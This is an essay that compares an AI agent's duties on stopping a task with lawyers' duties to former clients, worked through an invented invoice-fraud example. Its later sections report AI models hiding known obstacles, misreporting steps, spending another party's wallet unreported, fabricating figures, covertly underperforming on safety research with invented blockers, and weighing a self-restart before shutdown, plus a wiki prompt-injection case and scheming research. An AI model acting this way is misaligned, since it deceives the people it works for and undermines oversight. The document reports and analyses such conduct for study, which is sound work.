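# What an AI agent owes after it stops a task

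## How an AI agent stops, and what a lawyer owes a former client

An AI agent is a software system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps on someone's behalf. A chatbot answers a question about overdue invoices with text, but an agent with access to the accounts can also open and compare the files, write to a supplier and schedule a payment. Because an agent changes things outside the conversation, it leaves behind half-finished work, files, passwords that still work, and people who may not realise it has stopped. Professions in which one person acts for another have long had rules about stopping. The rules for lawyers are among the most developed, and lawyers too can stop before the work is finished, while still holding other people's papers and secrets.

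### The people and the software

An AI agent combines a language model, trained by a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI, with an ordinary program called the agent software. On its own, the model only turns text into more text. The software sends it the task and a record of everything so far, then reads the reply. If the reply contains a tool call, such as opening a file or running a query, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. This loop continues until the model replies without a tool call or the software stops calling the model. An instance is one run of this loop on one task, so it ends when the loop ends. Thousands of other instances of the same model may be running at the same time, but they have no access to what this one did unless somebody stored it where they can read it.

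The principal is the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. The operator is the business that deploys the agent and sets its instructions. A company that runs an agent on its own accounts is both. If the company hires a bookkeeping service that uses an agent, the service is the operator and the company is the principal. *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses "principal" more widely, for everyone whose instructions Claude should give weight to, including Anthropic. When an agent directs subagents, the constitution treats it as their operator or user. A subagent that stops may therefore leave its unfinished work with another agent, and the nearest human may be two steps away.

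Whether software can owe anything is an open question, so "duty" here means only what ought to happen after the agent stops, regardless of who is accountable.

The following example is invented. A company asks an agent to reconcile 500 supplier invoices, that is, to match each one against the company's orders and payments. At number 340 the agent finds approvals that look forged, and it withdraws. It leaves behind:

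- a batch of payments that it has submitted and that the payment system has not yet confirmed
- a job that it scheduled to run every night
- an access token, a string of characters that lets its holder into the company's systems
- a key, another secret of the same kind, which it copied into a script
- a draft spreadsheet
- knowledge of staff salaries

Nobody has looked at the last 160 invoices. The approvals look forged, but there may be an innocent explanation, such as an assistant who signs for a manager. If they are forgeries, the culprit could be a supplier or someone inside the company, and the agent has no good way to tell which.

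The spreadsheet will stay as it is until somebody opens it, but the payment batch and the nightly job will run on their own. These two are late effects, meaning changes that the agent started before it stopped but that happen afterwards.

### Four ways of stopping

Completion means the agent finishes the task. Withdrawal means it decides to stop before finishing. Dismissal means the principal or the operator ends the work. Failure means a breakdown ends the work, such as a crash, a dropped connection, or reaching a limit on time, money or the amount of text the model can take in.

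What happens to the leftovers from a stopped task depends mostly on whether the agent gets one more turn, meaning that the agent software calls the model at least once more while its tools still work.

An agent that completes its task has that turn, since it can clean up before it sends its final reply. So does an agent that withdraws, because it makes the decision during a turn and can choose what to do next. But in the loop described above, a reply without a tool call ends the run. An agent that announces its withdrawal before cancelling the nightly job may never get to cancel it, so it has to clean up first.

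A dismissed agent may or may not get a final turn. If the principal types "stop, we'll take it from here", the message reaches the model as text and the agent can respond. If someone kills the process, the run ends immediately, possibly between submitting a payment and recording it. An operator may also cut off the agent's access before telling it anything, in which case the agent can still respond but has no tools. An agent that stops because of a failure usually gets no final turn, unless the cause is a limit that the software can detect in advance and warn the model about while there is still room to act.

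US law has a very similar list for lawyers. The *Restatement of the Law Governing Lawyers*, a summary of US law by the judges, practitioners and scholars of the American Law Institute, appears in course materials from the American Inns of Court (2012). Under the Restatement, a lawyer's authority ends when the client discharges the lawyer, or when the lawyer withdraws, completes the agreed services, dies or becomes unable to act. The authority also ends when the client dies, which resembles a company shutting down with its agents still running. A lawyer's death is the closest match to an agent's crash, because neither the lawyer nor the agent can notify anyone afterwards. But one lawyer's death does not ordinarily end the authority of the other lawyers in the firm. An agent instance has no such backup unless the operator has arranged it. After a crash or a killed process, the principal can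 therefore rely only on what the agent did earlier and what the surrounding software does without it.

### Why stopping midway can do harm

Anthropic discusses an agent that discovers, in the middle of a task, evidence that its operator is running a massive fraud, and gives several reasons for caution about dramatic intervention. The agent often knows little about the wider situation, it cannot always check a claim or consult a colleague, and someone may have planted the evidence to provoke it. It can also repeat an error across many conversations. Raising concerns, asking for clarification or declining to go on is therefore generally better than acting alone.

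Anthropic says Claude should ideally raise concerns before it takes on a task, because an incomplete action can do more harm than either finishing or never starting. It compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation they have doubts about instead of stopping partway through.

In the invoice example, if the company had never used the agent, it would have 500 unreconciled invoices and would know it. Now it has 339 that the agent has dealt with, one in doubt, 160 untouched and a batch of payments on its way. It may also believe that all the invoices are being handled. That belief causes much of the damage, because people who think a job is under way don't do it themselves.

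The surgeon comparison fits best when the agent could have had doubts at the start. Here it could not, because the first suspicious approvals appeared at number 340. But surgeons also find things they did not expect, and one who decides not to continue still closes the wound before leaving. An agent that has to stop midway can similarly leave the work stable until someone else arrives.

Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic describes stopping as a "null action" that is rarely harmful, which is part of its case for having Claude comply when Anthropic genuinely asks it to pause. The two passages are compatible, because an action that is rarely harmful can still do harm sometimes, and the ability to halt an AI system can be valuable enough to outweigh some of that harm. But "null" describes only what the agent does, and the nightly job will still run tonight if the agent stops.

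Lawyers can also turn down a case more easily than they can leave one. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most US states have adopted with changes, and its ethics committee issues formal opinions on how to read them. ABA Journal's *When are lawyers barred from dropping client due to materially adverse effect?* reports that an April 2025 opinion confirmed that lawyers can ordinarily turn down a case for any reason, even a gut feeling. But one ground for leaving a case applies only if withdrawal has no "material adverse effect" on the client's interests. As the ABA's *Formal Opinion 523* summarizes it, withdrawal has such an effect if it significantly harms the client's ability to reach its legal objectives, raises the cost of the matter or delays it. This is unlikely at an early stage, but an agent that stops at invoice 340 of 500, with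 payments pending, will almost certainly cause extra cost and delay.

A lawyer may also withdraw on other grounds, some of which apply even if leaving harms the client. One is that the client persists in using the lawyer's services for something the lawyer reasonably believes to be criminal or fraudulent. If continuing would break the law, the lawyer must withdraw. Under the Restatement, a lawyer with certain weaker grounds, such as a client who insists on a course the lawyer finds repugnant, may not withdraw if leaving would do significantly more harm than staying.

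Who forged the approvals determines which of these the invoice case resembles. If the company is using the agent to push through fraudulent payments, a lawyer in the agent's place would have to withdraw. If a supplier is cheating the company, a lawyer would more naturally stay and tell the company, which is the victim. The agent has to decide without knowing who forged them. This is one more reason to care about what happens after the stop, since handling what it leaves behind carefully limits the damage if withdrawing was a mistake.

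### The lawyers' rules after the end

Four of the Model Rules cover what a lawyer owes a former client. The last column gives the closest match in the invoice example, though the match is loose for the token and the key.

| Rule | What it covers | After the representation ends | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Keeping the client informed | Lapses | Later questions from the company |
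| 1.16(d) | Protecting the client as the lawyer leaves | Applies at the end and for some time after it | The payment batch and the nightly job |
| 1.15 | The client's property | Lasts until the lawyer has returned it | The spreadsheet, the token, the key |
| 1.9(c) | The client's confidences | Continues | The staff salaries |

The duty to communicate is the first of a lawyer's duties to lapse. Rule 1.4 requires a lawyer to keep a client informed and to answer reasonable requests for information, and Desteian (2026), in *Quandaries & Quagmires*, a column on legal ethics in Minnesota, explains that this duty ends with the relationship. The ABA's committee concluded in a 2018 opinion that a lawyer need not tell a former client about the lawyer's own errors, largely because Rule 1.4 no longer applies.

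What remains is Rule 1.16(d). The earlier paragraphs of Rule 1.16 settle when a lawyer must leave, when a lawyer may leave, and when a court has to give permission or can order the lawyer to carry on. Paragraph (d) deals with what comes next. The D.C. Bar Rules of Professional Conduct Review Committee's *Final Report for Public Comment* (2026) reprints the current text. Upon termination, a lawyer must "take steps to the extent reasonably practicable to protect a client's interests". Four examples follow:

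- giving the client reasonable notice
- allowing time to hire another lawyer
- handing over the papers and property to which the client has a right
- refunding any advance payment that the lawyer has not earned or spent

The list of examples begins with "such as", so the duty is not limited to them. Under the last sentence, the lawyer may keep papers relating to the client as far as other law permits.

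The paragraph holds regardless of who ended the relationship or whether they behaved well. The District of Columbia makes this explicit in its version, D.C. Bar's *Rule 1.16*, which applies to "any termination" and calls for "timely" steps. The official comment adds that even a lawyer whom the client has discharged unfairly must take all reasonable steps to soften the consequences for the client. The same reasoning carries over to an agent that an operator dismisses over a false alarm, because the nightly job does the same thing whether or not the dismissal was fair.

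A discharged lawyer must protect the client but has lost the authority to act for them. The Restatement's comments address the period after a client has fired a lawyer but before the court has approved the departure. During that period, the lawyer ordinarily may act only when it is essential to protect the client's interests. So the lawyer cannot use the duty to protect the client as a reason to carry on with the job. If a dismissed agent has one turn left, telling the company that a payment batch is pending is safely within those limits. Cancelling the batch is much more doubtful, because the company may want the suppliers paid and has just told the agent to stop.

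#### What "reasonably practicable" asks

The phrase contains two tests. A step is practicable if the lawyer can take it with the means available. "Reasonably" means the step must also be proportionate, and the Model Rules elsewhere define the word by what a prudent and competent lawyer would do. The Law for Lawyers Today's *What lawyers owe former clients after representation ends* (2026) notes that returning the file and the unearned fees usually fulfils the duty, though ABA Formal Opinion 520 (January 2026) adds a limited duty to pass on important information missing from the file.

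How long the duty lasts is less clear. The committee's 2018 opinion treated Rule 1.16(d) as covering steps at termination "or soon thereafter". Desteian points out that Opinion 520 does not directly address whether that limit still applies.

Moses (2025) explains in *ABA Formal Opinion 516 Provides Clarity Regarding Permissive Withdrawal From Attorney-Client Relationship* that California lawyers may not end a representation on any ground without taking "reasonable steps to avoid reasonably foreseeable prejudice to the rights of the client". This wording focuses on what is likely to go wrong, whereas the Model Rule focuses on what the lawyer can still do while withdrawing. California also requires the lawyer to take these steps before withdrawing.

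The difference may be slight for people, since a lawyer who has left can still make a phone call the next day, but it is large for an agent. What an agent can practicably do depends on when its last turn ends and which tools still respond. If it still has access to the scheduler, it can switch off the nightly job in a single call. Once someone has killed the process, it can do nothing, and a standard of practicability excuses it completely. That is fair to the agent but doesn't help the company. California's order of events suits software better because the foreseeable damage has to be dealt with before the work stops.

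#### Property and confidences

Rule 1.15 requires a lawyer to safeguard a client's property and return it promptly on request, according to ABA Journal's *Which papers do lawyers have to return to former clients?*, a report on ABA Formal Opinion 471. States differ over what counts as the client's property. Minnesota's list, in the Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 1.16 Declining or Terminating Representation*, begins with everything the client delivered to the lawyer. The Minnesota rule also forbids lawyers to withhold the papers until the client pays.

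Rule 1.9(c) protects what the lawyer has learned. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers’ Duty of Confidentiality, Part V* notes that the rule treats revealing information differently from using it. A lawyer may not reveal a former client's information unless the client consents or another exception applies. A lawyer may use the information, but not to the former client's disadvantage unless it has become generally known. In the District of Columbia, lawyers may keep copies of a client's documents, but under the comment to Rule 1.16, these limits also cover the information in the copies.

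In the invoice example, these rules clearly cover the salaries and the spreadsheet. The copied key is harder to place because it is both the company's property and a secret, and it sits in a script where the next reader may not notice it. The payment batch and the nightly job match none of the four examples in Rule 1.16(d), which concern papers, money, notice and time, so only the rule's general words about protecting the client's interests cover them. A lawyer may also leave court deadlines pending, but those do harm when nobody acts, whereas a scheduled payment goes out unless someone stops it.

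### What agents in general owe

US common law treats a lawyer, like anyone else who agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control, as an agent with a duty of loyalty. Much of that duty is temporary. In the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), the ban on competing with the principal lasts "throughout the duration of an agency relationship", but the ban on using the principal's property or confidential information for the agent's own ends has no such limit. According to a textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, an agent who resigns may compete with the principal unless a contract forbids it, but still may not use what the principal confided. DeMott, the Restatement's Reporter (lead drafter), writes in *Defining agency and its scope* (2015) that an agent may owe the principal "lesser or no duties" once the relationship ends.

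Some statutes leave an agent with few duties after the relationship ends. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Termination of agency relationship* (1997), a real-estate broker whose agreement has ended owes the client only an account of all money and property and continued confidentiality, unless a written agreement adds more. The Maine Legislature's *Duration of the relationship* imposes much the same two duties on brokers there.

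By that standard, the company with the invoices could ask the agent to return its spreadsheet and token and to keep the salaries confidential. It would have no clear claim to a warning about tonight's job. A duty to warn would have to come from something like Rule 1.16(d), which requires more of lawyers than the law requires of many other agents.

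## Saying that it has stopped, and why

When the invoice agent withdraws at invoice 340, the company needs to know that the work has stopped, and it will want to know why. The agent's duty to report that it has stopped is much stricter than its duty to explain why.

The company will not give the last 160 invoices to anyone else until it knows that the agent has stopped. The agent can say so in one sentence that reveals almost nothing about anybody. If it also explains why, it may accuse an innocent person, pass on somebody's secret, or show a forger which forgeries it has noticed. Its reason may also be mistaken. So an agent will sometimes have good grounds for withholding its reason, but it is hard to think of a case in which it should let people go on believing that it is still working.

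### What lawyers say when they leave

Rule 1.16(d) requires reasonable notice to the client but doesn't mention reasons. Most clients get a reason anyway. Until the relationship ends, Rule 1.4 still requires the lawyer to explain matters well enough for the client to make informed decisions, and a client whose lawyer is leaving over an unpaid bill may prefer to pay it. The official comment to Rule 1.4 also forbids lawyers to withhold information for their own convenience, so a lawyer who wants to leave because of an embarrassing mistake can't use Rule 1.16(d) to justify concealing it. The ABA's 2018 opinion on lawyers' errors requires lawyers to tell current clients about serious ones.

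Explaining a withdrawal to a court is harder. A lawyer in the middle of a lawsuit usually needs the judge's permission to leave, and the judge may ask for a reason that the lawyer has promised to keep secret, such as the client's request to present false testimony. Under Comment 3 to Rule 1.16, the lawyer can tell the judge that "professional considerations" require an end to the representation, and the judge should ordinarily accept that as sufficient.

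The judge learns from this formula that the lawyer wants to leave and believes the profession's rules call for it, but not which rule applies or what the client did. ABA Formal Opinion 476 (2016) recommends similar restraint when the client simply hasn't paid. The lawyer should begin with the formula and, if the judge insists on more, disclose only what is necessary, in private or under seal where possible. Because lawyers also use the formula in routine cases like this, it conceals the reason for leaving. If they used it only for clients who wanted to lie, every judge would understand it as an accusation.

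Whether a vague reason is enough also depends on trust in the speaker. A lawyer who invents "professional considerations" to escape a tedious case risks professional discipline. An AI agent has no licence to lose, so a manager would have little reason to be satisfied with the same words from it.

Sometimes leaving quietly is not enough. Suppose a lawyer has written to a bank confirming that a client owns certain machinery, and then learns that the machinery does not exist. If the lawyer just leaves, the bank may still lend money relying on the letter. ABA Formal Opinion 92-366 (1992) allows a "noisy withdrawal" in this situation, in which the lawyer tells the bank that they no longer act for the client and no longer stand by the letter. This warns the bank not to rely on the letter without telling it what is wrong with the machinery or the client.

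A competent banker will guess why a lawyer has disowned a document. The ABA's committee accepted that disowning a document can reveal a confidence by implication, so it limited when lawyers may do it. A lawyer may disown the document if the client is using it for fraud or intends to. If the fraud is over and the lawyer doesn't know of any plan to use the document again, the lawyer may withdraw but may not disown it. In 2002 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed requiring noisy withdrawal from some securities lawyers, who would have had to notify the Commission that they had left for professional considerations. Many lawyers objected that clients would stop confiding in them, and the Commission never adopted the requirement.

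An agent also makes statements that other people rely on. The invoice agent has marked 339 invoices as dealt with, and the accounts department may pay them as a result. If the agent now doubts those marks, announcing that it has stopped does not correct them. It has to say that it no longer stands by the marks, which it can do without naming a suspect.

### What the developers ask for

Anthropic separates the two duties in much the same way. Under its constitution, Claude does not always have to give its reasons for declining, but it should be open about declining. It should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look for help elsewhere, and operators cannot override this protection. Claude also should not deliberately give a weaker result while presenting it as a proper attempt. This rule covers a kind of stopping that is easy to miss, such as when an agent only glances at the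 last 160 invoices but marks them all "reviewed".

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025), a model that cannot fulfil an instruction should be explicit about this, subject to limits on revealing privileged information, and then carry on with the instructions it can follow. If it cannot finish a task within the limits the user agreed to, it should notify the user and ask for approval to go further.

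How much an agent should explain when it stops depends on the case. In one example, a library assistant declines to reproduce a whole book, offers a summary and gives no reason. In another, a user asks the model to apply the security updates on a company's internal wiki, but the page contains instructions to switch off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrator rights. The model should name the suspicious instructions, explain that someone may have tampered with the page, and ask for confirmation. Saying only that it has stopped would be of little use, because the danger comes from a third party and the user is the person who can deal with it.

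Another rule in the 2025 version is close to the lawyers' formula. When local law forces the model to leave something out of an answer, the model must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without disclosing the information itself.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists the changes, including a new structure built on five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should now be open about what they know and don't know. The new version also gives explicit guidance on supporting human oversight. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) compared the text with an earlier version and reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the model should flag signs of misalignment, weakened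 oversight and any disagreement it has with a decision. An agent that stops because it disagrees would be expected to tell the people overseeing it, which is closer to a duty to give reasons than anything in Anthropic's rule on declining.

The section on controlling and communicating side effects, however, lost authority between October 2025 and October 2026. It had "root" authority, which no operator or user could override, and now has only user-level authority, which either can override with an explicit instruction. thezvi regrets the change but relays a view that it makes little practical difference, given what users could already authorise. It could matter for an agent that leaves a payment batch pending, because an operator who tells the agent to keep quiet about side effects may be suppressing the warning the company most needs.

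Two examples in the 2026 version are close to the invoice case. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a model that may pay a supplier's recurring bills under $5,000 without asking. It must stop if the supplier's bank details change, a familiar sign of fraud. In the other example, a user wants a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model must not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay.

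### What agents leave out

Both companies acknowledge that their models do not yet fully behave as these documents describe. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The new models and GPT-6 Astra scored about the same on most other alignment tests. The system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, describes the omitted obstacles as "known", according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. So the model had detected the obstacle but left it out of its report, which made the work appear complete.

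OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. This suggests that the models can report an obstacle but often don't unless asked, so operators can reduce the problem by asking. They should be careful about also asking for brevity, because an obstacle is easy to leave out of a short report. It is unknown whether shorter reports caused any of the omissions. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* notes that OpenAI describes the model as more concise by default than earlier ones and advises developers to reconsider instructions such as "be concise".

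An earlier model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. OpenAI cancelled its release in September 2026, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reports that it was less honest than its predecessor about which steps it had and had not taken. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, saying that developers want a model that stays within its permissions but doesn't give up lazily "when it hits friction". GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy, but it fell short on staying within scope and telling users what work it had done. Rewarding a model in training for getting past obstacles may well also make it worse at admitting that an obstacle has stopped it, although OpenAI has not shown that this happened.

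An omission from an agent's report can go unnoticed for months. In June 2026, an OpenAI research model needed test currency to finish a programming task. It checked 362 wallet addresses, used one that belonged to someone else to pay the network fees, and left the spending out of its final summary. The currency had no market value. OpenAI did not discover the spending until three months later, when it reviewed old activity, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent*. In another case that OpenAI disclosed, a model could not retrieve some figures and made them up.

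Training can reduce this kind of behaviour, at least in tests. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with the evaluation group Apollo Research to measure "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. After they trained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against such conduct before acting, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Some serious failures remained, and the models may have behaved better partly because they recognised that they were being tested.

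Agents sometimes give notice well without being told to. The Russian business outlet Инк describes an OpenAI model that was working as a researcher's assistant when it read on Slack that its instance might be shut down for an upgrade. It considered scheduling an outside job to restart itself but decided against it. Instead, it saved handover notes and sent the researcher a direct message about the coming interruption.

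The direct message matters because a notice has to reach somebody. An agent that runs overnight can write an honest final reply that nobody opens for a week. A subagent reports to another agent, which may leave the problem out of its own summary. An operator therefore shouldn't depend on the model alone. The agent software can detect when the loop has ended and count how many invoices have an entry in the spreadsheet. Even after a crash, it can automatically tell the company that the run ended with entries for 339 of 500 invoices, though it can't supply the reason.

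### Whether the stated reason is the real one

People can check a notice against the log and the spreadsheet, but a reason is harder to check. There is a good deal of evidence that the reason a model gives may differ from what changed its behaviour.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. The rest of the time, the models gave a plausible argument for an answer they would not otherwise have chosen. Both models are old now, and answering quiz questions is very different from doing office tasks.

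OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, published on 4 November 2026, is more recent and closer to real work. OpenAI researchers had noticed that on safety research the model added needless preliminary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported blockers that did not exist or that it had caused itself (as quoted by thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*). One project was stuck for days until the researcher switched to another model.

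To test this, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with identical technical content, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one task looked like safety research and the other like ordinary work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the other. The older GPT-5.6 Sol performed essentially the same on both.

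OpenAI then removed groups of runs to see what accounted for the gap of six percentage points:

| Runs that OpenAI removed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| Those in which Astra openly refused | 5 points |
| Also those in which its private reasoning contained a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also those in which its private reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

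Most of the shortfall came from runs in which Astra expressed a passing doubt but neither refused nor recorded any decision to hold back. The doubt may not have caused the poor work, since doubts may be more common on tasks that Astra finds harder. Still, a researcher who read only Astra's messages would have thought the problem was technical, although the doubt in its reasoning was a better clue.

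OpenAI found no sign of a strategy to obstruct safety research and thinks excessive caution is the most likely explanation. The gap grew by half when Astra was instructed to be careful. The company also found that, in certain tests, one of the automatic graders used in training rated quietly reduced help above both open refusal and full completion, which would teach a model to stop without saying so. It could not establish that the grader was responsible.

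People who read the report disagreed about how sinister this is. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought the model was merely uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to break rules. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that an aligned model would just tell the user it didn't want to help. Nanda's point holds even if roon is right about the motive. According to IT之家, OpenAI accepts that a model may refuse some requests, as long as the user knows what it will not complete. Astra could have told the user which part it had not done without mentioning its misgivings.

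For the invoice agent, this means that "I stopped because of possible fraud" is weak evidence of why it stopped. It may have stopped for another reason, such as a long and tedious file, and used the possible fraud as an excuse. An observation is more useful because somebody else can check it. If the agent writes that two signatures on invoice 340 look different from the same managers' signatures elsewhere, an accountant can compare them in a minute, whatever made the agent stop.

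### When the reader may be the forger

Suppose an accounts manager gave the agent its task and may also have forged the approvals. The agent has to decide what to write without knowing whether the manager forged them.

| What the agent sends | If the manager is innocent | If the manager is the forger |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasons to the manager | The manager can check the approvals and stop the payments | The manager learns what to alter or delete |
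| Bare notice to the manager | The manager finds someone else to finish, who may pay invoice 340 | The manager learns less, and can start another agent on the job |
| Bare notice to the manager, reasons to a second person | The company can investigate, and the manager may resent it | Someone else can secure the evidence |

Bare notice keeps less secret than it seems to. If an agent that normally explains itself stops at invoice 340 without explanation, a forger learns where to look. The lawyers' formula avoids this because it covers many situations, but agents have no such convention. Bare notice does withhold the details, which may be worth something if the forger has used several methods and the agent has spotted only one. But it also keeps those details from an innocent manager, who may well tell the next agent to continue from 340.

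Telling a second person works best, and the rules for lawyers who act for companies take this approach. Under Rule 1.13, the lawyer's client is the organisation, not the manager giving instructions. A lawyer who learns of serious wrongdoing that is likely to harm the organisation must normally report it to someone higher up, and to the board if necessary. A lawyer who then withdraws or is fired over it must do what seems necessary to make sure the highest authority knows that the lawyer has left. This stops a dishonest manager from quietly replacing the lawyer.

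An agent has much less freedom to seek out a second person to tell. OpenAI bars its models from enforcing law or morality, for example by whistleblowing, and from going beyond the agreed scope even when that would seem to help the user. An unrequested email to the finance director about a manager's suspected forgery would be hard to reconcile with these rules. Anthropic's reasons for caution, such as the risk of planted evidence, support the same restriction.

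The operator can solve most of this in advance by naming a second contact in the agent's instructions, someone who neither assigns the work nor approves the invoices. Reporting to that person is then part of the task. If a bookkeeping service runs the agent, the service's supervisor is an obvious choice. Two people are harder to corrupt than one, though the second contact could also be involved in the fraud.

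If the agent has no second contact, it should usually tell the manager what it saw. The forger may be a supplier or another employee, and the manager is then best placed to act. If the manager is guilty, withholding the reason would have protected little. But if the evidence points at the manager in particular, for example because the suspect approvals came from the manager's own account, the agent should say that it has stopped, state openly that it is leaving out the reason, and rely on the log to preserve the details for whoever investigates.

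The agent should not make up a harmless reason in any of these cases. "I ran into a technical problem" might keep a forger calm, but it would send an honest manager to fix a fault that doesn't exist, as Astra did to OpenAI's researchers. The excuse would also give the company reason to doubt the rest of the message, including the part about the payments.

### The message

If there is no second contact and nothing points at the manager in particular, the invoice agent could send this:

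> I stopped reconciling the supplier invoices before finishing. I dealt with invoices 1 to 339, stopped at 340, and have not looked at 341 to 500. A batch of payments I submitted is still unconfirmed and may go out unless someone cancels it. I stopped because the signatures on the approvals for invoice 340 look different from the same managers' signatures on other invoices. I do not know why, and there may be an ordinary explanation. I did not check the signatures on all of the first 339, so my work does not prove that those approvals are genuine. Someone who did not approve invoice 340 should look at it before anyone pays it. The handover record is in the same folder as the draft spreadsheet.

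The notice is in the opening sentence because a busy manager may read nothing else. "The work is not finished" prevents the manager from taking "stopped" to mean "done". The numbers let the company give the remaining invoices to somebody without repeating the first 339, and anyone can check the numbers against the spreadsheet.

The payments come before the reason because the batch may leave tonight, while the company can look into the signatures tomorrow. The agent reports the batch and leaves the decision to the company. The message doesn't mention the nightly job because the agent should have switched it off before writing. If it couldn't, it should warn the company about the job alongside the payments.

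The agent gives its reason by describing what it noticed about the signatures, without using the word "forged", and then acknowledges that there may be an ordinary explanation. This makes the message easier for an innocent reader to act on, because asking a colleague about a signature is a much smaller step than accusing them of a crime.

Asking the manager not to rely on its checks of the first 339 invoices is the agent's version of a noisy withdrawal. The agent matched those invoices with orders and payments before it had reason to look closely at signatures, and without this warning the accounts department might take its marks as clearance. The request for someone who did not approve invoice 340 brings in a second reviewer without suggesting that the manager is guilty. A guilty manager can ignore the written request, but it is also in the log.

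The message can stay short because its last sentence gives the location of everything else. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI's guide for GPT-6.2 Astra recommends asking for final answers that make sense to someone who has not followed the work, without shorthand left over from the model's reasoning. This matters because the manager may forward the message to someone who has never heard of the agent.

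If the operator has named a second contact, that contact should get the whole message, plus a line saying who assigned the task and what the assigner has been told. If the evidence points to the manager, the manager's copy should leave out everything about signatures and approvals. The agent can write instead: "I am not giving my reason in this message, and please do not rely on my work on the first 339 invoices until someone has checked it." Both copies should keep the warning about the payments.

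## Describing the unfinished work to whoever takes over

The company knows from the message that the invoices are unfinished, but a bookkeeper or a second agent would need more information to finish them. Whoever continues from invoice 340 needs to know why the agent accepted some invoices that didn't quite match their orders, and whether it is safe to send the payments again.

A lawyer who takes over a case has similar questions, and the old file often doesn't answer them. Formal Opinion 520, issued by the ABA's ethics committee on 21 January 2026, addresses when the previous lawyer has to answer them.

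### What a former lawyer has to answer

According to the official abstract, which *ABA Publishes a new Ethics Opinion* (2026) reprints, Rule 1.16(d) sometimes requires a lawyer to answer questions from the former client or the new lawyer. Four conditions apply:

- the lawyer learned the information while representing the client
- it is not available from another source
- it is important to the client's interests in the same matter
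- answering is reasonably practicable

The Law for Lawyers Today lists information that a lawyer leaving a case can pass on, such as facts nobody wrote down, the reasons for a strategic choice, and whether the lawyer found a witness believable. If the new lawyer asks for this information, the old one must first confirm that the client agrees.

According to a summary of the opinion by Spahn, a lawyer at McGuireWoods, a former lawyer doesn't have to track down information they don't have, reread a court file to refresh their memory, produce new written work, or answer repetitive and very time-consuming requests. In its ethics advice column, the law firm Stinson (2026) applies these limits to a lawyer who withdrew from a lawsuit because the client was untruthful and months behind on fees. The client later demanded a memo covering all the work, facts and legal arguments, with citations. The lawyer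 doesn't have to write it, but might still have to explain a particular decision if the new lawyer asks.

ABA Journal's *Lawyers must provide information to former clients, but there are limits* describes the three illustrations that end the opinion. In the first, a convicted client's new lawyer asks the trial lawyer about strategic decisions, and the trial lawyer has to answer. In the second, the client is selling a business, and the new lawyer asks why the contract leaves out certain terms. The former lawyer has to answer here too, because the sale is still going on. In the third, the contract is already complete, and a litigator investigating a malpractice claim against the former lawyer asks why that lawyer took certain steps. The former lawyer can refuse, because the claim is a different matter from the contract.

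Desteian considers the duty fairly uncontroversial but finds the support for it shaky. The text of Rule 1.16(d) doesn't mention answering questions, so the ABA's committee relies on general professional norms and on authorities from two states. One is a 1998 case in which a Wisconsin court found that a lawyer had violated the state's version of Rule 1.4 by ignoring a successor's questions. But the committee itself says that Rule 1.4 stops applying when the relationship ends. The other is a California decision about a rule the state has since replaced.

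Desteian also thinks the opinion fits badly with Formal Opinion 481, the 2018 opinion under which lawyers need not disclose their own errors to former clients. If protecting a client can require a lawyer to explain their strategy, it's hard to see why it would never require them to mention a serious mistake. The first illustration makes this more awkward because the new lawyer is calling to find out whether the trial lawyer performed badly enough to undo the conviction, and the answers could also help a malpractice claim.

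One way to reconcile the two opinions is to read Opinion 520 as being about answering questions and Opinion 481 as being about volunteering bad news. A former lawyer could then keep quiet about a mistake until somebody asks the right question. This reading is coherent, if not very attractive, but it only works while the former lawyer is still available to answer.

### Why the agent has to write first

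A lawyer who leaves a poor file can still answer questions about it six months later, but an AI instance can't, and starting another instance of the same model doesn't bring back what the first one knew.

If the agent software kept a complete log, the new instance could work out a good deal from it, but it would still be interpreting the log as any other reader would. If the bookkeeper asked why the first instance accepted invoice 212, the second might well give a plausible reason that the first never had.

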